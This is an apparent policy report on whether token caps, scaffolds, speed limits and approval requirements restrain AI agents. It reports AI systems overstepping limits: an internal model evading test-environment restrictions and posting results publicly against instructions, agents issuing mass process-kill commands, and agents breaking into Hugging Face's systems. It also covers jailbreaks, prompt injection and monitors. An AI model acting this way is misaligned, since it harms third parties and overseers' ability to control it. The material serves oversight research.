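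A cap has this effect because longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget runs out on the longest tasks first. For each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI identified the successful run that used the fewest tokens across all agents. Even these runs used more tokens when the task would take a person longer.

Token use tracks task difficulty only loosely, though. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* compared token use with experts' ratings of how long coding tasks would take, and found a rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 would mean an identical order. Of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7 per cent used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. The result differs from AISI's partly because AISI looked at the success that used the fewest tokens, while this comparison counts every token the agents used, including wasted ones. Wasted tokens would also count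 towards an operator's cap, so the cap would stop some easy tasks and let some hard ones through.

AISI's cyber ranges are longer tests, set in simulated networks. In the range called The Last Ones, an agent must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to stealing data from a protected database. AISI's estimates of how long this would take a human expert vary from 14 to 20 hours. None of the models AISI tested finished the range on a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

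AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of a plateau, and required no particular technical skill from the operator. The best run completed 22 of 32 attack steps.

In the later data that McFadyen and colleagues used, the oldest and newest of five models did level off before 100 million tokens. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seems to have reached the limit of its ability. The newest, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, had already completed most of the steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that a version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The test networks were small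 and undefended, and the agents began with access to them, so the results are weak evidence of how an attack on a well-defended company would go.

### Where the budget hardly matters

On HealthBench, a model responds to a conversation about someone's health, and an automated judge grades the response against criteria written by physicians. All six models' scores levelled off within the typical budget of 16,000 tokens, and raising the cap to 10 million barely improved them.

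AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work. An agent that writes an exploit can run it and see whether it works. A model advising someone about chest pain has no such test, and thinking longer will not give it medical knowledge it lacks. McFadyen and colleagues consider this plausible but note that the scaffold or the automated judge may also have hidden some improvement.

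Splitting the budget between ten attempts raised the pass rate on HealthBench from 50 to 78 per cent. However, a task counted as passed if any one of the ten answers was good enough, and the judge used the physicians' list of criteria to find it. A patient without that list would not know which answer to follow.

If harmful advice behaves like medical advice in this respect, a budget throttle would do little to prevent it. A 20,000-token cap would stop a network attack almost immediately but leave plenty of room for a dangerous answer the model already knows. HealthBench does not test harmful requests, so this is only an analogy, but it is a good reason not to rely on one cap for both hazards.

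### How far would an operator have to cut?

The figures for the narrow cyber tasks allow a rough estimate of how sharply a budget cut shortens the time horizon. AISI does not make this calculation itself. If the horizon grows as a power of the budget, then 20 times the budget for 7 times the horizon gives:

Exponent = ln 7 / ln 20 ≈ 0.65

An operator would have to divide the budget by 2^(1/0.65), or about three, to halve the horizon, and by about 35 to reduce it to a tenth. The exponent for the model that went from 40 minutes to 4 hours is 0.60, which leads to much the same answer.

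Both inputs are rounded, which affects the result. If the true horizons were 2.5 and 12 hours, halving the horizon would take nearly a fourfold cut in compute. If they were 1.5 and 16 hours, it would take a cut of about 2.4 times. The 14-hour figure is especially uncertain. In May 2026, AISI's narrow suite had only six tasks of 8 hours or longer, and the longest was 12 hours. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the estimate extends a fitted curve beyond the data.

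A single exponent may also not fit the whole range of budgets. In a comment on *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026), Toby Ord, who studies inference scaling, read METR's charts as showing that some models' horizons grow as the fifth power of compute or faster at low budgets, but slowly at high ones. If he is right, a cut at the top of the range would remove little capability, while the same proportional cut lower down could remove nearly all of it.

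New models can also do more within the same cap. Before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, AISI estimated that the 80 per cent horizon was doubling every 4.7 months with the budget held at 2.5 million tokens. A sevenfold gain takes log₂ 7, or 2.8, doublings, which is about 13 months. By then, a new model limited to 2.5 million tokens could do what today's best model does with 50 million. This estimate uses the same rounded figures and suite of tasks, and assumes the trend continues. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well ahead of the trend, so the real interval could be shorter.

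The cyber range results show a similar pattern. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, while Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8.

To keep the horizon constant, an operator would have to cut the budget by a factor of three every 4.7 months, or about fifteen in a year. After a year, a cap of 2.5 million tokens would fall to around 160,000, which would also prevent much ordinary work. A peroxide warehouse doesn't need to keep tightening its limit, because the temperature a given product needs stays the same from year to year.

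Each new model can do more under the same token cap, but it also has more to gain from having the cap removed. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the capability trend was about 60 per cent steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

### The same model with a different scaffold

An agent's score depends on its scaffold as well as its token budget, because the scaffold affects how much the agent gets from each token. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, on these games with two scaffolds, which ARC Prize calls harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

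ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that adjusts how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness (nearest $100) | Cost, Provider Adapter (nearest $100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
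| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The same model's best score was 62.7 per cent with one scaffold and 99.9 per cent with the other, the Provider Adapter. On the games it solved with both, at the same effort setting, it used 49 per cent fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

An operator can lower a model's effort setting without changing its weights, but how much capability this holds back can depend on the harness. In the Standard harness, lowering effort from max to low reduced the score by 45 points but increased the cost. In the Provider Adapter, the score varied by about three points across all effort settings. An operator who had tested the setting only in the Standard harness would have badly overestimated how much capability it held back in the Provider Adapter.

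OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the difference using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later also found an improvement.

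A token cap goes out of date when somebody improves the scaffold, even if the model and the cap stay the same. Operators would need to test the cap with the best scaffold they can find, including any that a determined user might build.

### Can less reasoning make a model less safe?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Shortening these steps saves tokens, but it may make the model worse at detecting harmful requests and instructions from an attacker. Two papers from 2025 tested this on fairly small models, and their results for harmful requests conflict.

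In *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models Under Compute Constraints*, Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters to reason safely and keep to a requested length. They then gave the models 60 jailbreak queries (requests worded to get past a model's refusals) and used an automated judge to decide whether each response was safe. The share of safe responses increased as the reasoning grew from 512 to 3,600 tokens.

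They also tested quantization, which stores the weights with less precision so that the model runs faster and needs less memory. With 8-bit weights, safety fell by only 3 to 7 per cent. With 4-bit weights and 512 tokens of reasoning, the share of safe responses to the 60 queries fell from 40 to 10 per cent. Quantization is not a throttle, because it changes the weights, but an operator could easily combine the two to save money.

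Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested 12 open-weight models with reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. When a model reached its limit, their software ended the reasoning and asked for a final answer. If a model was about to stop early, the software added "Wait" to keep it reasoning.

Longer reasoning helped models resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model processes. QwQ-32B ignored about 35 per cent of the planted instructions with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75 per cent with 16,000. Its success at keeping secrets it had been told to protect also rose, from about 60 to 80 per cent. But longer reasoning barely changed how often the models refused openly harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused around 70 per cent of them at every budget.

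Differences between the tests may explain why these results conflict with those of Balaji and colleagues. More reasoning might help a model recognise a harmful request disguised by a jailbreak, but a plain request has no disguise to see through. Balaji and colleagues also trained their models on examples of safety reasoning, which may have taught the models to make better use of longer reasoning. But Wu and colleagues included some models with safety training too, and found no clear gain. The result from Wu and colleagues deserves more weight because it covers more models and a wider range of budgets, and it agrees with earlier work by Zaremba and colleagues on OpenAI's models. With only 60 queries, a score of 40 per cent has a standard error of about six points, so small differences between reasoning lengths could be due to chance.

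Wu and colleagues also found a case where less reasoning was safer. They checked whether the reasoning itself contained something an attacker would want, such as a secret key or harmful instructions, whatever the final answer said. By this measure, one model's resistance to prompt injection fell from about 90 per cent with 100 tokens to below 20 per cent with 16,000. Their explanation is that every extra token is another chance to write something harmful. If each token carries at least a small risk p, the chance of a slip in L tokens is at least:

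1 − (1 − p)^L

A slip in the reasoning does not always cause harm, since an attacker may be unable to read it or have no use for it. Hiding the reasoning helps, but is not a complete defence when a model can use tools while it reasons, because a tool call can do damage before the model gives a final answer.

For a throttled agent, prompt injection is probably the most important of these problems, because agents constantly read web pages and files that other people wrote. An operator who saves tokens by shortening the reasoning before each action may end up with an agent that is less capable but easier to hijack. Limiting the number of actions instead would preserve the reasoning before each one. Neither paper tested agents on long tasks, so it is unknown how much this would help.

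## What changes when a model runs slower or with less autonomy?

A token budget can stop a job before the model finishes it. A speed limit only delays the job, and an autonomy limit only requires a person to carry out or approve some of the steps. How well speed and autonomy limits protect people therefore depends on how well people use the extra time or control.

### Harm per day and harm per task

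The formula for slips in a model's reasoning also applies to an agent's actions. If each action has a chance q of being harmful, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harmful act in N actions is:

1 − (1 − q)^N

The formula does not include speed. If q is 1 in 10,000, a job of 10,000 actions carries a 63 per cent risk, whether the agent finishes it in 17 hours at ten actions a minute or in a week at one action a minute.

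The risk per day falls from 76 to 13 per cent, so an operator who counted incidents per day would see a large improvement. But slowing the agent reduces the expected total only if less work gets done. If customers still want the same work, the same expected number of incidents is spread over more days.

A constant q is a simplification. Toby Ord proposed a similar model for ordinary failures in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If the chance of failure per unit of work is constant, an agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 per cent chance of completing two days' work. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analysed 10,664 agent runs and found that this geometric decline fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

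Ord has since concluded that an agent's failure rate probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that a comparison across tasks cannot establish this, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks have a 10 per cent chance of failure each hour and the other half 1 per cent. In the first hour, 5.5 per cent of the tasks fail. After twenty hours most of the hard tasks have failed, and only about 2.2 per cent of the remaining tasks fail in the next hour, even though each task's hourly chance of failure has stayed the same.

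These studies counted failed tasks, not harmful acts, so they support only the general form of the formula. If the risk varies from one action to the next, the formula becomes the product of a separate (1 − q) for each action, which still does not include speed. Speed would matter only if it changed the risks themselves, for example if running the model slower gave a person time to check each action.

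### Time to interrupt

Slowness helps when the harm takes many actions and somebody can stop the agent partway. If the harm needs n actions and the agent takes r actions a minute, people can interrupt it only if:

n / r > time they need to notice and respond

Suppose an agent needs 600 actions to copy a company's customer records and delete the originals, and the staff need four hours to notice and cut it off. At ten actions a minute, the agent finishes in one hour. The staff can stop it before it finishes only if it runs slower than 2.5 actions a minute. At one action a minute, they stop it after 240 actions. Those 240 actions have still happened, and if the agent copied the records before deleting anything, the staff may save the originals but be unable to undo the loss of customers' privacy.

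Ten slowed copies that share the work take ten actions a minute between them and finish in one hour again. The limit therefore has to cover the total across all copies, including those under different accounts. The copies may still finish quickly even if some of the work can't be split. If 120 of the 600 actions have to happen one after another, the ten copies need two hours for those and 48 minutes for the rest, which is still less than four hours. These times are the shortest the copies could achieve, because parallel copies may coordinate unreliably, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) caution in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*.

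The time people need to notice can also depend on the agent's speed. If the staff become suspicious only after k actions, and then need d minutes to respond, the condition becomes:

(n − k) / r > d

Suppose staff notice a problem after an agent's 100th action and need three hours to stop it. A slow agent with 500 minutes of work left can be stopped in time, but a fast one with 50 minutes left will finish first. If everything looks normal until the last action, no speed limit will give staff time to stop the agent.

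Running a model more slowly doesn't give people time to stop harm that takes a single action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal session in which Claude Code, the company's coding agent, tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (small groups of programs on a computing cluster). It had also queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of chips in the middle of training jobs. An automated check blocked the commands. A limit of one action a minute would hardly have delayed them, because such a limit restricts only the number of commands, regardless of how much each one affects.

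The margin is also easy to lose. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) mentions a Fast Mode for the model Opus 4.6 that produces output 2.5 times as fast as the regular service. If an agent spent nearly all its time generating text, Fast Mode would cut the ten hours in the example to four and use up the staff's entire margin.

### Four levels of autonomy

Engineers graded autonomy long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely controlled undersea machines. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* has five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) piloted a question based on those roles for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and participants found the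 options slow and difficult to interpret. Four levels are enough to compare what each one blocks.

| Level | Harm it can block | Harm it does not block |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only: a person carries out every step | The agent's own mistaken or hijacked actions | A harmful user who follows the advice, or an honest one who follows bad advice |
| Approval of each action | Actions that the reviewer recognises as harmful | Harm that the reviewer wants, or that the request does not reveal |
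| Approval of exceptions: the agent asks only about listed kinds of action | Listed actions that the reviewer recognises as harmful | Unlisted actions, and harm built up from ordinary steps |
| Free action | Harm slow enough for somebody to interrupt | Harm that is complete before anybody responds |

Requiring a user's approval can prevent harm the user doesn't want. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager and go beyond what the user would allow, or misjudge how far the effects will spread. An attacker may have hijacked it with planted instructions, or it may have a goal of its own, which Anthropic says it does not currently see in practice. In each case the agent departs from the user's wishes, so a user who understands the approval request has a reason to refuse it. But a user who wants to attack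 a hospital's network would approve the action, so stopping the attack would require someone else, such as the operator, to be the approver.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even a model that only gives advice in text can affect the world through people who rely on its recommendations. But a person who has to copy each command by hand will manage only a few a minute, so restricting a model to advice also limits how fast it can act. The restriction therefore protects better against harm that takes hundreds of quick actions than against harm that takes one dangerous piece of knowledge.

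Careful approval also slows an agent. If a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each request, 600 actions take five hours. If the agent takes ten actions a minute, the reviewer has six seconds for each, so an operator who wants people to read the requests may have to slow the agent down in addition to requiring approval.

Approving only exceptions saves that time, but somebody or something has to recognise them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a classifier that used a language model to sort tools by their consequences, such as deleting or spending. On 100 new tools, it matched human annotators on the main kind of action 90 per cent of the time. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the error rate on ordinary ones may be lower. But the classifier used only the tools' names, descriptions and input formats,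 so it could misclassify a harmful tool with a harmless description.

### The case for separating autonomy from capability

Researchers disagree about whether autonomy should rise with capability. Morris and colleagues, as summarised in *Defining AI Agents*, hold that AI systems reach higher levels of autonomy as their general capabilities advance. Feng, McDonald and Zhang reply in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that a developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step, or let a weak one run freely on simple tasks. They also separate autonomy from the range of actions open to an agent. An agent that runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy even if it can use only a calculator.

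One proposal is for an independent body to certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, and to recertify it whenever its tools or surroundings change. To find that level, testers would first run the agent alone, then add human help until it passed. This test could fail to distinguish an agent that is too weak to work alone from one that is designed to wait for permission.

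Field data support separating a model's capability from the autonomy it is given. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly, without the jumps at each model release that one would expect if it depended on capability alone. Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than users gave them.

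An agent's autonomy also depends on who supervises it. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 software developers about how much freedom they gave their agents in 11 kinds of work, from planning to testing. Differences between developers explained 27.6 per cent of the variation, and differences between the kinds of work only 2.1 per cent. Most of the variation remained unexplained, but a company that sets one policy for all its developers can still expect them to give their agents very different amounts of freedom.

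Restricting a capability may not make a model much safer, because the capability remains latent, as Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) note of external controls in *No More, No Less*. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* acknowledges that an agent that can earn money by itself and one that needs only a simple approval to do so pose similar risks.

### Do people read what they approve?

Users of Claude Code hand over more control as they gain experience. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, so some of the rise may just be people changing the settings to suit their preferences.

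Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble. That is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent), so danger was not the main reason. On the company's programming interface, which customers use to build their own agents, people were involved in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67 per cent on complex ones, such as searching for unknown security flaws. Anthropic used Claude to make these classifications and warns that Claude tended to overestimate human involvement.

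According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off by August 2026. When the agent asked for permission, users approved 97 per cent of requests. That figure alone does not prove that users were careless, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented, so they were willing to say no, although people often reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

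A better test is whether reviewers refuse a request they ought to refuse. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one permission request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. They caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

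If a reviewer catches a fraction c of harmful actions, the earlier formula becomes:

1 − (1 − q(1 − c))^N

If a model takes 600 actions, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one causes harm is 45 per cent without review. Reviewers who catch 13.6 per cent of harmful actions reduce it to 40 per cent, and a check that catches 89 per cent reduces it to 6 per cent.

These catch rates may not carry over to ordinary work. The testers worked in an artificial environment with no projects of their own at risk, and Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing manual approval with its automated check. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, the check missed 17 per cent of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, and the company wrote that the check was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. The decline in catch rates over a session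 is harder to dismiss, because the testers' lack of a personal stake stayed the same throughout.

Independent research also finds shallow review. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 64 per cent of developers said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Even among those who carefully read most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61 per cent. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to check requests less closely, and they showed no sign of compensating with other safeguards. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the others. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect how many incidents they hear about. The developers were volunteers who described their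 own habits, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern.

Part of the problem is that approval requests can give reviewers too little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most requests in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. That study found weaknesses in user review in 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 of them users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request gave them too little information. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line code changes were less likely to approve four of the riskier kinds of action without scrutiny, which suggests that having something concrete to read helps.

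Asking users for approval less often does not necessarily lead to better decisions. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved each action individually, another relied on an automated reviewer, and the third set rules in advance (allow, ask or never). The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but about 60 per cent of the excessive actions went through, compared with about 40 per cent when people approved each action and 46 per cent under automated review. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they postponed most decisions, and they then approved most of the excessive actions when asked. Yan compared whole designs, so the experiment cannot show which feature made the difference.

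People in Yan's study who were asked to approve each action still stopped about 60 per cent of the excessive ones, far more than Anthropic's testers did. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of everyday actions and had good reason to object to seven of the 18. The testers had to spot one dangerous command among many routine ones, which is closer to supervising a generally well-behaved agent.

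A long record of approvals does not show that a person trusts the agent. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue. They recommend that permission systems not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. They also recommend distinguishing the refusal of one action from the refusal of a whole approach, since an agent refused one command for deleting a database might otherwise try another.

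Anthropic argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells agents and benefits from fewer interruptions, but the evidence on tired reviewers supports its argument. It proposes instead that people be able to monitor an agent and intervene when necessary. This works only if people can respond before the harm is done, so the agent's speed matters more when an operator replaces approval with monitoring.

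## How easily can the operator lift the limits?

An operator can lift any throttle because throttles depend on software, staff and chips that the operator controls. The table gives rough estimates of how long this takes for a developer with engineers available.

| Limit | What lifts it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Token cap, effort setting or speed cap | A new value in the serving software | Minutes |
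| Missing tools or required approvals | A new permission for an agent or an account | Minutes, or weeks if a security team checks it first |
| A weak scaffold | A better scaffold | An afternoon to write, days to test |
| A shortage of chips | Rented or purchased chips | Hours if a supplier has spare capacity, months if not |

The scaffold change can be very small. OpenAI nearly tripled a model's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings. At least one operator has also restored a whole service quickly. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government lifted its controls on the model Claude Fable 5 on 30 June 2026, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The company had had more than two weeks to prepare.

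A chip shortage is harder to end, but it may not limit capability where it matters, because an operator can still run one job at full capability by making other customers wait. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI ran short of computing capacity in September 2026 because customers were using its new model Astra so heavily. OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan but kept serving existing ones.

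### What a customer can change

The developer controls the servers, but it often lets customers choose a model's effort level. On one capability index, Grok 4.7 scores 46 at high effort and 42 at low, so a customer who starts at low effort can recover the four points by switching to high. Such a setting saves money, but it can't protect others from the customer. It limits the customer only if the developer removes the higher settings.

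Customers can also pay to exceed some caps. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic let subscribers use up to half of their weekly allowance on it for the first week. After that, they could pay for more with usage credits.

If a customer's only limit is a budget in dollars, a price cut loosens it. In September 2026 Anthropic cut the price of reusing material that Claude has already processed by 75 per cent, which should make long-running agents cheaper, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). If reuse made up half of an agent's bill, the bill would fall by 37.5 per cent, and the same budget would pay for 1.6 times as much work.

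Customer limits also reveal little about how much a developer uses its own models. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. The AI Security Institute's cyber runs capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 each, so even the median researcher's daily use would equal the cost of about 60 such runs.

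### Limits that companies lifted in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic restricted several models in 2026 and later lifted some of the restrictions. Most were pauses, which stop training or use altogether, or safeguards aimed at particular subjects, rather than throttles. They still show how operators treat a limit they can undo.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. The model got around the restrictions on its test environment and posted results on a public website, although it had been told to post them only on the company's chat service. After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused its own staff's access to the model.

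Before restoring limited access, OpenAI built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions during long jobs, added a monitor that reviews a whole job and can pause it, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It then replayed a small set of the jobs that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. The command timed out before it ran, so the low rating was partly due to luck.

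The closest case to an operator lifting an autonomy throttle came after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says that OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. The company soon restored code execution through a more limited and secure route, then decided on each remaining workload separately. On 18 August, a significant number of workloads involving Astra were still waiting for stronger security.

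OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This kind of training rewards a model for good results on tasks. The company held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August after putting new safety and security requirements in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). By then it had begun to isolate risky programs from the internet and had expanded its monitoring. Staff were expected to pause the activity if the monitor raised a top-priority alert and they could not show within 30 minutes that it was false.

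Restarting a paused training run gives a model new capability, while lifting a throttle releases capability the model already has. A developer that pauses training therefore has a less capable model to guard in the meantime.

**Fable 5.** On 12 June, three days after the model's launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related model Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same flaws.

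The suspension lasted about 18 days. During that time, Anthropic trained a new content filter and reported that it blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models, faster reports of safeguard failures and more joint research. It described no change to the model itself. So the government restored a capable model based on a better filter and a set of promises, both of which someone has to maintain.

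**Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.** In September, Anthropic released the successors to both models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls them two configurations of one model. Fable 5.1 is open to the public and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards, only to vetted partners. The June versions worked similarly. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explained that Fable 5 passed higher-risk requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, to answer.

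Anthropic decides who gets which configuration, and a partner needs only approval to switch. Nachez reports in *Same model, different safeguards* that Anthropic describes the safeguards as a layer applied at inference time, separately from the weights. This lets the company give one customer more capability while everyone else stays restricted. It also means that only a configuration change separates the public service from the restricted one.

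In all of these cases except the Fable 5 suspension, the developer imposed the limit, set the conditions for lifting it and judged whether it had met them. Outsiders may not know whether a limit is still in force. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September after further incidents. Around 1 December, Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reported that it was still unclear whether the pause had ended.

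### Why operators want to lift limits

A developer that has paid to train a capable model earns less from it while customers can use only part of what it can do. Safeguards also cost money. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference computing it covers. Developers may already plan to lift a limit when they impose it. When OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra in August, it said it would eventually release the model (Axios, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

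Investors may add to the pressure, although the evidence is mixed. On 30 November, less than two weeks after its stock market debut, Anthropic announced that it had pushed back training of its next model from November to January. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays". But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares rose by roughly 7 per cent when the market opened. This counts against the idea that investors always punish caution, although one morning's trading cannot show that they reward it.

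Competition makes it harder for a developer to wait. Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because leading American developers are often only a few months apart, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. OpenAI's leaders said that their September pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, and that such decisions are difficult when a company doesn't know whether other laboratories apply comparable standards, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026). The two companies had taken opposite positions in August, when Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were strong enough for it to continue and, days later, OpenAI paused some of its work, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted.

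A period without incidents can also make a limit look unnecessary. Several weeks after OpenAI restored access to its long-running model, it had seen no serious attempt to get round the new safeguards, and it was adjusting them to interrupt people less often. It says that it did this without weakening them, and the first version was deliberately cautious, so the adjustment may have been sensible. But a quiet record is easy to overrate. If each job has a 1 in 100 chance of a serious incident, the chance of seeing none in 300 jobs is:

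0.99^300 ≈ 5 per cent

So 300 jobs without an incident are reasonable evidence that the rate is below 1 in 100, but they cannot rule out 1 in 1,000, which would still mean an incident every few days for a service that runs hundreds of jobs a day. These jobs also ran under the limit, and an operator would see few incidents whether the limit was working or was never needed. The record alone therefore cannot justify removing the limit, which may be needed later, as the refrigeration at Bhopal was after it had been taken out of use.

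### Anthropic's pause commitment

A company can try to resist these pressures by promising in advance to keep its limits. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards required at each level of capability. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026.

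Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for its new policy. First, its tests could not clearly establish whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, so the results were weak evidence of the need for industry-wide action. Second, governments had moved slowly and prioritized competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to achieve some of the higher safeguards alone. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also introduces regular public risk reports and a list of nonbinding safety goals.

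Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that binding commitments are harder to get right than he once believed, because a company may end up bound to something that does little for safety. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights against state-backed attackers within about two years without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting deployment severely enough to have a similar effect. He opposed such a slowdown if other developers carried on. He also feared that the old policy distorted risk assessment, since staff knew that declaring a model dangerous would trigger very demanding requirements.

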